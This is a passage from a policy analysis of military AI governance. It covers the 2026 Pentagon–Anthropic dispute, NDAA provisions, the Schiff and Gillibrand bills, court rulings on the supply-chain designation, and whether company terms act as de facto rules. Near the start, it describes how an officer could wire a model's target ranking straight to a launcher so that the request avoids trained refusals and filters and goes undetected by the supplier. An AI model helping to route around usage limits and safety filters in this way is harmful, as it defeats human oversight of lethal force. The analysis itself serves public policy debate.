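| The launcher fires unless the officer cancels | Unclear | Probably allowed if the department has approved the launcher for this use | Allowed if the officer's oversight is "appropriate" | Allowed |
| The launcher fires without review | Forbidden | Probably allowed if department policy permits it | Doubtful under the wording, but Google has no veto | Allowed |

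Anthropic's answer at the second step is unclear because the company has described its limit in different ways. Its complaint refers to warfare "without human oversight", and an officer with a cancel button provides some oversight. But the principle Amodei stated in June requires a human to make the final decision, and an officer who does nothing for 30 seconds may not have made one.

If the department has not approved the launcher for autonomous use, the officer violates Directive 3000.09 at both of the later steps, whichever company made the model. A commander could stop the practice and punish the officer without consulting any usage policy. The companies' terms matter more if senior officials have approved the weapon. Anthropic's terms would still forbid the final step, but OpenAI's contract would probably allow it.

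The companies differ in what they could enforce. Claude might refuse the final request, but if it complied, Anthropic could not detect or block the launch. OpenAI might block it with a filter, even though the contract probably allows the use, and the Pentagon could then complain that the company had obstructed a lawful operation. Google's filter might also block it, until the government asked for a change. xAI could have filters too, but under the reported terms it would have no contractual grounds to object to a lawful launch.

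The officer could avoid most of these obstacles by never asking the model to fire. A short program could take the ranked list from the first step and send the top entry straight to the launcher. The model would receive the same request as before, so it would not obviously trigger a trained refusal or OpenAI's filter. Anthropic's terms would still prohibit the arrangement, but the company would probably learn of it only if someone with access reported it.

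## What Congress has enacted and proposed

A company can limit how the military uses its AI only through a contract the Pentagon signs, but Congress can impose limits without the Pentagon's agreement. Emil Michael argued in February that limits on the military should come from Congress. Rozenshtein noted that Congress had set no substantive rules on which military uses of AI are acceptable, though each of the last three defense authorization acts contains provisions on autonomous weapons or military AI. In 2026, members of Congress proposed much stricter provisions.

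### The power to make rules for the armed forces

Article I of the Constitution allows Congress to "make Rules for the Government and Regulation of the land and naval Forces". Congress used this power to enact the Uniform Code of Military Justice, and could also use it to ban a weapon or set conditions for using one. Congress also controls military funding. The Constitution forbids it to fund the army for more than two years at a time, so a president who wants a fleet of autonomous drones has to keep asking Congress for the money.

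Article II makes the president commander in chief, and Congress and the executive branch disagree about how far Congress's power over the military extends. Most lawyers think Congress could forbid weapons that select human targets but could not order a brigade to hold a particular hill. A law requiring officers to spend at least five minutes on each target would be a harder case, because the administration could argue that it interferes with command in battle.

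Courts have upheld Congress's limits even against an officer who was following orders. During an undeclared naval war with France, Congress authorized the navy to seize American ships sailing to French ports. The Adams administration told captains to also seize ships coming from French ports. Captain George Little seized one in 1799, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1804 that he owed the ship's owners damages, because the president's instructions could not authorize a seizure outside the statute. In 2006 the Court struck down President George W. Bush's military commissions for prisoners at Guantánamo Bay, partly because they departed from rules Congress had enacted.

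Congress has also given internal military guidance the force of law. In 2005, after American guards abused prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, it barred the military from using any interrogation technique that the Army's field manual did not list. The Army could still revise the manual, but officials could no longer ignore it. Congress could do the same with Directive 3000.09.

### What is already law

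Most AI legislation that Congress has enacted since late 2022 has been part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defense policy (Kraus 2026, *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*).

Congress began its work on autonomous weapons by asking for information. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes how the duties to report on Directive 3000.09 grew. The fiscal 2024 act required briefings on changes to the directive, and the fiscal 2025 act added yearly reports on lethal autonomous weapons. Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 act added written notice of each waiver within 30 days. The notice must describe the weapon and give the reason for the waiver and its expected duration. It must be unclassified, but the department can attach a classified annex.

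These duties apply only after officials have made a decision. If the deputy secretary waived senior review of a drone on 1 March, Congress might not hear of it until 31 March, when troops could have been using the drone for weeks. A waiver could also last longer than the department estimated without a new notice, so Basumallik and colleagues suggest requiring an update whenever that happens.

The fiscal 2026 act, which President Trump signed in December 2025, also required the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026 (Section 1535). At the end of June, there was no public sign that it had done so. The committee, led by the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must send Congress a policy for evaluating and governing advanced AI by 31 January 2027. The policy must include guardrails to "maintain appropriate human decision-making",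 in the words of Basumallik and colleagues. The committee has no budget or staff of its own and has to meet only once every three months.

Section 1533 comes closer to a standard for the software itself. It requires a Pentagon team to develop a framework for assessing AI models' performance, testing, security and "compliance with ethical principles". The department must then use the framework to assess its major AI systems. But Congress did not say how well a model must perform, and Kraus warns that a department so tolerant of risk may carry out the assessments with less concern for safety than the text suggests.

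The definition of a major system also leaves a gap, because it covers only systems with at least 500 users a year and excludes those still in research or testing. A targeting tool used only by sixty planners at one headquarters would not qualify, even if they prepared thousands of strikes with it. The schedule is slow, with the framework due by June 2027 and the assessments by January 2028, about two years after the act became law. In those two years, the military could adopt eight new models from a company that released one every three months.

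The fiscal 2025 act's provision on AI and nuclear weapons is a statement of national policy, not a ban. The policy is that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action.

| Provision | Type | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024, changes to Directive 3000.09 | Duty to report | Requires a briefing within 30 days |
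| Fiscal 2025, approvals and deployments | Duty to report | Requires a yearly report through 2029 |
| Fiscal 2026, section 1061 | Duty to report | Requires written notice of each waiver within 30 days |
| Fiscal 2026, section 1535 | Duty to plan | Creates the steering committee and requires a policy by January 2027 |
| Fiscal 2026, section 1533 | Duty to plan, then to assess | Requires a framework by June 2027 and assessments by January 2028 |
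| Fiscal 2025, nuclear weapons | Statement of policy | Affirms human action in carrying out a nuclear order |
| Fiscal 2026, section 1532 | Limit on use | Bars the department from using models made by the Chinese company DeepSeek |

The only firm limit on use in the table depends on who made the model, not on how the military uses it. Older laws that apply to all weapons add some requirements, such as completing realistic operational testing before a major weapons program goes into full production. But that rule may not cover a small drone on a fast-track program, and the law sets no acceptable error rate for any weapon.

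Congress has set standards for how the Pentagon reports on autonomous weapons and assesses AI models. These provisions do not specify how reliable an AI weapon must be, and they do not forbid any kind of autonomous attack. Congress also encouraged speed in the fiscal 2026 act by creating an alternative route for testing new software, meant to "enhance agility".

### Two bills that would set limits

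Democrats introduced most of the 2026 bills on military AI, several of them in early June, while the armed services committees were writing the fiscal 2027 NDAA. Senators Adam Schiff of California and Kirsten Gillibrand of New York took different approaches.

#### Schiff's HALO Act

Schiff's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), would write much of Directive 3000.09 into law and tighten it. A designated commander would be accountable for every attack, or class of attacks, by an AI-enabled weapon, however much the AI had contributed. That commander would have to exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control", a stricter standard than the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment". But the bill defines the designated commander as the highest-ranking officer with command authority over the weapon. Taken literally, this could make a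 general far from the fighting accountable for thousands of strikes, while the officer who examined the target has no comparable duty.

Several provisions address weaknesses in the current system. A semi-autonomous weapon would be exempt from senior review only if it had no "capability" to act autonomously, whereas the directive considers how the military intends to use it. If a drone could hunt for targets by type, the Army could no longer avoid review by telling operators to select each tank themselves. Testing would be mandatory under every acquisition process and would have to include realistic civilian activity. Tests of the drone that mistakes school buses for armored vehicles, for example, might have to include buses.

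The bill would also require uncrewed weapons to stop selecting new targets if they lost contact with their operators. The directive already applies this rule to semi-autonomous weapons, and Schiff's bill would extend it to autonomous ones. A drone searching for tanks behind enemy lines would become useless whenever the enemy jammed its radio, though the ability to operate despite jamming is one of the main reasons for wanting such a drone. Supporters could reply that a weapon nobody can call back is the most dangerous kind, especially if civilians may enter the area after launch.

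The HALO Act's definition of an autonomous weapon needs work. It changes the directive's "select and engage" to "identify, select, or engage". Because of the "or", a missile that homes in on a ship an officer has chosen might count as autonomous, since it engages its target without further input. Yet the bill elsewhere classes such a missile as semi-autonomous. The definition could therefore require three senior officials to review many ordinary guided missiles.

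#### Gillibrand's S. 4656

Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill, would ban the department from developing, buying or using autonomous weapons, including drones that hunt tanks, with a short list of exceptions. The main exception is for supervised weapons, such as the Phalanx gun, that defend bases and crewed ships, aircraft or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. These weapons could fire at missiles, drones and other military objects but not at people.

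This ban is stricter than the one Anthropic wanted. Except in defensive uses, it would clearly forbid a launcher that fires unless an officer cancels, because a supervised weapon is still autonomous. Anthropic's terms left that case unclear.

The bill's exceptions may be too narrow in places. Directive 3000.09 does not require senior review for supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vessels, but the bill has no matching general exception, so an uncrewed ship might not be allowed to defend itself against drones with an autonomous gun. The Golden Dome missile shield could also fall outside the exceptions, because the bill allows "local defense" of a defined area or a valuable asset, which does not obviously cover a shield for the whole country.

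Unlike the directive, the Gillibrand bill would also cover software that is not part of a weapon. AI that recommends targets for lethal operations would need written approval from an official at undersecretary level or above. Before approving it, that official would have to ensure that the department had tested it and documented its known limitations. The officers accountable for using it would need enough information to understand its important recommendations, as far as technically feasible. The department would have to notify Congress 15 days before first deploying a new category of such software, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances. Since only a new category requires notice, replacing one company's model with another's might not trigger it.

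Makers of frontier models would also have to report dangerous behavior they had not previously disclosed. A company would have seven days after discovering it to tell the Pentagon, which would then have seven days to tell Congress. This would use the company's knowledge of its own model without giving it a say in operations. For instance, a supplier that learned its model took unauthorized actions would be legally required to warn the Pentagon, whatever its contract allowed.

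### The Senate and House versions

The Senate Armed Services Committee chose a less restrictive approach in its draft of the fiscal 2027 NDAA, which it finished on 10 June. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) says the draft largely follows a bill that two Democrats, Senators Chris Coons of Delaware and Jack Reed of Rhode Island, had introduced two days earlier. The committee's Republican majority accepted their text. It also included substantial parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona and Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report that Kelly's provision was meant to keep humans in authority over lethal force. Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan had proposed a separate bill.

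The draft would give legal force to the directive's review process and to its standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". Under the draft, meeting that standard would require that operators can supervise a system, intervene or end its operation, and take manual control if it fails. The system would also have to give them adequate data for monitoring and keep records of how it selected targets. A weapon that nobody could stop after launch would have difficulty meeting these requirements, although the directive does not rule one out.

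The committee also proposed a repository of system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Near misses are useful because they reveal faults before anyone dies. If an officer rejected a recommendation to strike a clinic, investigators could look for the same error elsewhere in the target list. Officers would have to report mistakes that did no harm, which a commander under pressure to show success with AI may not encourage.

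The Senate draft would forbid the use of AI in any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation" of a nuclear weapon. A bipartisan group of lawmakers sought such a ban in 2023. Gillibrand would also ban AI from choosing nuclear targets. The Senate draft would allow a president to make the final decision personally but rely on a list of targets produced by software.

The committee's text urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association. The Senate Armed Services Committee says its bill would permit a new combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems. The draft would also make the testing office responsible for checking that weapons work against enemies who adapt. The Pentagon proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds the same year.

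The House left more to the Pentagon. Its Armed Services Committee approved a bill on 4 June, according to *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (Roll Call, 2026). The full House had passed its version by mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared it with the Senate committee's. The House committee's plan would extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning and give the Pentagon a year to update its policy. The new policy would need procedures to identify who is responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending an attack, but the Pentagon would write most of the details.

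The table compares the two individual bills with the committees' proposals.

| | Schiff | Gillibrand | Senate committee | House committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone that hunts tanks by type | Allowed after senior review, but it must stop selecting targets if it loses contact | Banned | Allowed after senior review if operators can supervise and stop it | Depends on the revised directive |
| Separate software that recommends targets | Outside the main weapons rules | Needs senior approval and notice to Congress | Covered by the wider rules on military AI, in less detail | Covered if it is part of mission planning |
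| Human role | A commander has ultimate "control" | AI may not replace accountable human judgment | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" and "ultimate human responsibility" | The Pentagon must identify who is responsible |
| Records and incidents | Records of target selection; incident repository | Logs; companies must report incidents | Records of target selection; repository that includes near misses | Details left largely to the Pentagon |
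| Nuclear weapons | Humans stay in decisions critical to a president's orders | No AI in choosing targets or carrying out a launch | No AI in the decision to launch | No ban reported |

None of these proposals would clearly have prevented the strike on the school in Minab. Gillibrand's bill might have helped most, because officials would have had to document the limitations of target-recommendation software such as Maven before deploying it, and they might have noted Maven's reliance on old records. Schiff's proposal would require a weapon to give its operator information about the quality of the data it uses. That is close to what reviewers needed, but the requirement applies to weapons, and Maven is not one. Better records of target selection would at least help investigators establish how much Maven's recommendation contributed to the strike.

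### The compromise text of 8 December

On 8 December 2026 the House Armed Services Committee released the final version of the fiscal 2027 NDAA, which House and Senate negotiators had agreed on. Smith (2026), in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, reports that it ran to 4,110 pages and that the House Rules Committee planned to consider it the next day. The Senate wanted to combine it with other legislation, including a measure to keep the government funded after 11 December. The bill was not yet law when it was released, so the fiscal 2026 act was still the latest in force.

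It is not clear whether the Senate's framework or the House's plan for mission planning survived the negotiations. Neither appears among the sections on procurement and research listed at the start of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). They could still appear later in the act, since the previous year's provisions on autonomous weapons and AI models were in Titles X and XV.

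Among the opening sections, section 113 concerns standards for networked, autonomous weapons that destroy small drones, and section 226 concerns autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels. These standards could cover safety, performance or whether equipment from different companies works together. If the sections become law, it will be harder still to claim that Congress has set no standards for autonomous weapons, even without the broader Senate framework.

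Section 212 covers the testing office's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports. Lawmakers appear to be responding to the loss of the deputy posts and of the links to old reports.

### The case for and against legislating

The strongest reason to legislate is that officials can rewrite a directive on their own authority, but not a statute. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urges Congress to include these guardrails in the fiscal 2027 NDAA.

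Like a treaty, a statute would narrow what "all lawful purposes" allows. If Congress banned AI from deciding to launch nuclear weapons, the ban would cover models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, as well as any software the military wrote itself. Michael's objection that nobody elected Anthropic to make policy would not apply to a statute, since voters elect Congress.

Critics of legislation have good reason to worry about outdated rules. In 1993 Congress banned research that could lead to production of new low-yield nuclear weapons, and it did not repeal the ban until 2003. A ten-year delay would be very long in AI, where a law that required a particular testing method might soon oblige the Pentagon to use an obsolete one. Congress does return to the NDAA every year, though, and it has added to its rules on Directive 3000.09 in three consecutive acts. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that a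 detailed law could expire after one or two years unless Congress renewed it. This would force lawmakers to revisit mistakes, but it would also let useful protections lapse if they could not agree.

Losing flexibility is a bigger problem with a ban than with a duty to test or keep records. Gillibrand's possible difficulty with uncrewed ships shows how hard it is to list every acceptable use in advance. Michael made the same complaint about Anthropic's terms. Congress can include an emergency waiver, but it must then decide who may grant one and for how long. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Senate draft does not directly address the directive's existing waiver, so it is unclear whether the deputy secretary could still use it.

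Vague wording would avoid some of this rigidity, but if Congress enacted "appropriate levels of human judgment" without explaining it, the Pentagon could say that lawmakers had endorsed its current interpretation. The Senate draft is better because it adds requirements that testers can check, such as a way to end an attack. It still sets no minimum time for reviewing a target, so an officer could comply by glancing at a screen for a few seconds.

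Enforcement may be the hardest part. Courts rarely allow individual members of Congress to sue over a broken reporting requirement, and a foreign family harmed by an unlawful strike would still face most of the same obstacles. Congress may also have trouble finding out about a violation on a classified network. In 2014 the Obama administration released five Taliban prisoners in exchange for Bowe Bergdahl, a captured American soldier, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law required. GAO concluded that the Pentagon had broken the law, but nobody was prosecuted. The Pentagon's report on the testing office is overdue, which suggests that deadlines alone still do not guarantee that Congress gets an answer.

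But a law can affect conduct without a lawsuit. Military lawyers would tell commanders that an attack that violated it was illegal, not just contrary to policy, and an officer would have firmer grounds for refusing to carry it out. Congress can also withhold money to enforce its demands. In the fiscal 2026 NDAA, it withheld a quarter of the travel budget of Hegseth's office until the Pentagon handed over unedited video of its strikes on alleged drug boats. It could withhold part of the budget for an autonomous weapon until the committees received the test results.

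## Whether company policies become the de facto rules

One interpretation of the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is that company terms had become de facto rules, meaning limits that govern conduct in practice although no public authority enacted them. The argument has four steps:

1. Congress has enacted few limits on military uses of AI.
2. The military can rewrite or waive its own rules.
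3. Company terms restrict what the military actually does with AI.
4. Company terms are therefore the working rules.

The claims about Congress and the military are largely correct. The recent defense acts set only one firm limit on use, a ban on models made by DeepSeek, and the Pentagon can replace Directive 3000.09 as long as it tells Congress. But a gap in public rules does not show that companies have filled it, so the argument depends on whether their terms restrict anything.

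The conclusion is also too broad, because the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement restrict an officer whatever a company's terms allow. More plausibly, company terms are the only limit on some uses that law and military policy permit. The launcher that fires without review is one example, because Anthropic's terms would forbid using Claude in it even if senior officials approved the weapon.

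Rosen comes close to this view, but writes only that companies "attempted to impose limits through usage policies", which leaves open whether they succeeded. Tillipman's title, *Military AI Policy by Contract*, describes a similar situation. Hegseth also assumed that the terms had force when he accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over operations.

None of the three wants company policies to serve as the rules. Rosen and Tillipman want public institutions to set them, and Hegseth wants suppliers to set none. The best argument for relying on company terms is that a private limit is better than no limit until Congress acts. That argument holds only if users obey the limit, it covers most suppliers, and it lasts under pressure.

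### Obedience and coverage

There is some evidence that officials treated Anthropic's terms as binding. In a March memorandum, Emil Michael complained that the company had questioned a use that its terms "clearly permitted", which suggests that someone had checked the use against the terms. The Pentagon also spent about three months negotiating over the exclusions, which it probably would not have done if it had planned to ignore them.

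However, no public evidence shows that either of the two final exclusions ever changed an operation. Amodei said that, to Anthropic's knowledge, they had not slowed the military's adoption of Claude. Officers may have obeyed the exclusions, or they may never have wanted to do what the terms prohibited, so compliance alone would not show that the exclusions constrained the military. Anthropic's earlier ban on using Claude to plan strikes did restrict something the military wanted to do, but the company gave up most of its restrictions during the negotiations.

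In February, Claude was the only model in use for the military's most sensitive work, so Anthropic's policy briefly applied to nearly all such work that used a frontier model. The policy never applied to the narrower software that guides many drones and missiles, or to programs the military wrote itself. It applied so widely because Anthropic was temporarily ahead of its rivals, not because they shared a standard. xAI accepted "all lawful uses" four days before Anthropic's deadline, and by May at least seven companies had agreed to the same or similar terms.

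### The pressure on Anthropic

The government threatened Anthropic with much more than the loss of its Pentagon contract, worth up to $200 million.

When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. He then threatened to name Anthropic a supply-chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first would treat Anthropic's product as too dangerous to buy and the second would treat it as essential. The government never used the act, so no court decided whether the government could use it to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the company's limits.

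Together, the two threats show how weak a supplier's position can be. The military can switch to a company with looser terms if it can replace the product, and if it can't, the government has a stronger reason to compel the supplier.

On 27 February the government went well beyond canceling a contract. Trump's order covered agencies that have nothing to do with weapons, and the housing finance regulator was among those that stopped using Claude. He warned of "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help during the transition. Hegseth told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company, including work unrelated to defense. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the Pentagon then canceled its contracts with Anthropic and told its staff to remove the company's products within 180 days.

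Anthropic told the California court that these measures could eliminate between half and all of its defense-related revenue and cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026. Even $2 billion would be ten times the maximum value of the Pentagon contract. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns. Anthropic had reason to emphasize the damage, but the government did not rebut the estimate. A smaller company facing a proportionate loss might have given in.

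### What the courts decided

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Hegseth based the designation on two procurement laws. Judge Rita Lin heard the California case, which also covered the orders of 27 February. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge under a 2018 law on supply-chain security.

| Government action | Intended effect | Result in court |
|---|---|---|
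| Trump's order to federal agencies | End all government use of Anthropic's products | Lin stopped agencies from carrying it out in March and ruled in August that it was unlawful retaliation |
| Hegseth's order to military contractors | End all their business with Anthropic | Lin blocked it in March and ruled in August that he had no authority for it |
| Designation under the older procurement law | Exclude Anthropic from national security systems | Lin blocked it in March and ruled it unlawful in August |
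| Designation under the 2018 law | Exclude Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain | The D.C. Circuit left it in force in April and upheld it in September |
| Threat to use the Defense Production Act | Obtain Claude without Anthropic's limits | No ruling, because the government never used the act |

Lin's injunction of 26 March restored the situation that existed before Trump's order. Techdirt's *Hegseth's War On Anthropic Encounters The First Amendment* (2026) quotes her as finding it "deeply troubling" that the government apparently treats any vendor that pushes back as an "adversary". But she did not require the Pentagon to use Claude and left it free to switch suppliers by lawful means.

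On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reported that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of courts managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. They agreed to decide the case quickly, but until then the Pentagon could keep removing Claude despite the California injunction.

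At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The models that replaced Claude are black boxes too, so the government also relied on its lack of trust in Anthropic.

#### Contract dispute or retaliation

In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism without first giving it a chance to respond. One piece of evidence was an email Michael sent Amodei on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation. Michael wrote that the two sides were "very close" to agreement on a contract, although he had just described Anthropic as an unacceptable threat to national security. Anthropic lost only its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional authority and its claims against agencies that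 had taken no final action.

The D.C. Circuit rejected the retaliation argument a month later. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy throughout 2024 and 2025 and had acted only when the company refused a contract term. "The nub of this dispute was contractual," he wrote, as quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

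Lin had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same history. She noted that the Pentagon had also accepted Anthropic's two limits for about two years, and that officials raised no concern about supply-chain risk until the disagreement became public.

Katsas explains the timing better, because Hegseth's January memorandum set a new policy that was incompatible with limits the Pentagon had previously accepted. Lin better explains why a housing regulator had to stop using Claude and why contractors had to end unrelated business with Anthropic, since a disagreement over a military contract doesn't account for those broader measures. The two courts were reviewing different measures, so each could be right about part of the government's response.

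#### What the rulings leave open

Both courts were deciding whether the government may punish or exclude a supplier. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own AI vendor. Katsas held that the secretary's job includes weighing the risks of a new technology, but he was discussing what the Pentagon may keep out of its systems. Neither court ruled on who should set limits on AI in weapons, whether command oversight is enough, or whether the military may use a fully autonomous weapon. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not restore its limits, because the Pentagon would still not have to buy Claude.

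The September ruling could nevertheless make other companies' limits harder to maintain. The 2018 law defines a supply-chain risk partly as manipulating a system to "deny" its operation. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority read "deny" in its ordinary sense of declining to allow something. Judge Henderson warned in her dissent that this reading would cover any contractor "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the Pentagon considered unreasonable.

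CCIA, a technology trade association, backed Anthropic in the case, but Henderson's warning raises a problem for suppliers, because building an effective way to enforce their limits may also give the Pentagon grounds to exclude them. OpenAI says it controls filters that can check and block requests, so it may fit her description better than Anthropic, which could not block anything. However, the Pentagon has accepted OpenAI's terms and has shown no public sign of wanting to use the law against it.

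Anthropic has asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on dictionary definitions when Congress's wording pointed to a narrower set of threats. The court had not announced a decision on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would agree to a rehearing. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch. Three cases are too few for a confident forecast, but they make a rehearing a serious possibility.

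### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

Anthropic's limits applied only to users of Claude, so once the Pentagon had finished moving to other companies' models in September, they no longer restricted its work. This did not require a final court ruling, and it would have happened even if the move had been difficult.

A company with a much better product might have more leverage. In April, while the Pentagon was removing Claude, news reports cited in Lin's ruling indicated that the National Security Agency, part of the Department of Defense, had begun using Anthropic's new Mythos model. Anthropic was offering Mythos for defensive cybersecurity. The reports suggest that parts of the government still wanted Anthropic's technology, but they don't suggest that those parts would accept its limits on weapons to get it.

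The military had replaced a reluctant AI supplier before. In 2018, after thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, Google decided not to renew the contract. Palantir and other contractors continued the work, which led to the Maven Smart System, so Google's refusal did not stop the military from using AI in targeting.

### How Google and OpenAI changed their policies

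After the Maven protests, Google published AI principles in June 2018 that ruled out weapons whose main purpose was to injure people and surveillance that violated international norms, but allowed other military work. Google removed these exclusions in February 2025. Two senior executives argued then that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to support national security. By May 2026, Google had accepted "any lawful use" of its AI on classified systems.

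OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company deleted that phrase but kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons or harm people. It said it wanted to allow national security work such as cybersecurity projects with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with Anduril, an arms maker, on defenses against drones. A little over two years after deleting the phrase, it agreed to allow use for "all lawful purposes".

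No statute or court order required either company to change its terms. Some of the changes had respectable reasons, since a complete ban on military work would stop an army hospital from using a model to schedule appointments. But a company can rewrite its terms more easily than the military can rewrite its policies, which undermines the argument that company terms are the de facto rules because the military can change its own. The Pentagon must tell Congress within 30 days when it changes Directive 3000.09. OpenAI had no such duty, and its deletion drew wide attention only after The Intercept reported it.

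The directive has also been more stable than Google's ban on weapons, which lasted less than seven years. Its central standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" dates from 2012 and remained in the 2023 revision, although the new version that Trump ordered may change it.

A company can still refuse particular projects after loosening its general policy. Google left the Pentagon's drone-swarm contest a year after removing its ban on weapons. Such refusals limit what one company does, but the Pentagon can give the work to another.

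### Whether refusing achieved anything

Anthropic's defenders can reply that its refusal had value even though the Pentagon replaced Claude. For example, it may have delayed or changed what the military did, though the evidence for delay is weak. The military kept using Claude during the months it took to replace it, including in the war with Iran, and there is no public evidence that the dispute postponed an autonomous weapon.

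There is better evidence that the refusal influenced other companies' contracts. OpenAI strengthened its surveillance terms under criticism, and Google's reported terms address the same two uses that Anthropic had excluded. The companies might have raised these subjects anyway, but the public dispute made them hard to ignore. The effect on weapons was small, because both contracts leave most of the important decisions to the Pentagon.

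#### Public attention and legislation

The refusal also drew attention to a subject that few people outside the field had followed. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists court briefs supporting Anthropic from retired senior officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google. Their support for Anthropic's challenge to its punishment does not prove that they agreed with its limits on weapons.

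The dispute likely contributed to the bills of June 2026, which lawmakers introduced just over three months after the blacklisting. These bills included bans and mandatory human control, whereas the provisions on autonomous weapons or military AI in each of the three previous defense acts mostly required reports and plans. Since Congress was already legislating on these subjects, it might have passed new rules without the dispute, so how much the dispute contributed is uncertain. Much of what the bills proposed may also not become law.

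This is the strongest reply because it holds even if Anthropic's terms did not govern the military. By refusing in public, the company acted as one of Feaver's "fire alarms", and lawmakers could respond whether or not the Pentagon kept using Claude. If Congress enacts limits, they will apply to every supplier.

#### A common line among companies

Another reply is that the Pentagon could replace Anthropic only because Anthropic's rivals accepted the Pentagon's terms. This is somewhat persuasive. In February it was uncertain whether the other three companies would accept them. If all four had insisted on excluding the same uses, the Pentagon would have had to compromise, use weaker models or try to compel one of them.

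A common refusal fails if one capable supplier accepts the contract. Suppose each of four companies has an 80% chance of refusing and decides independently. The chance that all four refuse is about 41%, and with eight companies it falls to about 17%. In practice companies watch one another, so one refusal might encourage others, but it also makes the contract more valuable to whichever company accepts. Under American antitrust law, rivals that agree to refuse together risk a lawsuit, even though each may refuse on its own.

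Drug makers have come closer to enforcing such a limit. By 2016, more than 20 American and European companies had restricted sales of their products for use in executions. Some states postponed executions because they could not get the drugs. Others bought from small pharmacies that mix drugs to order, and many kept their suppliers' names secret. In 2024 Alabama carried out an execution with nitrogen gas. The companies' combined refusal had more effect than one company's could have had, but it did not end executions and made them less open. The Pentagon could similarly work around AI companies' restrictions by adapting models that anyone can download or by building its own for classified networks.

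A common line among companies would also be harder to justify on democratic grounds. When Anthropic alone declines to sell, the military can go elsewhere, and elected officials still decide whether to build the weapon. If every capable supplier refused, the companies would in effect make that decision for the country, at least until the government developed an alternative. Their terms would then be much closer to de facto rules, but Michael's objection that nobody elected the companies would be stronger, and the government would have more reason to use the Defense Production Act.
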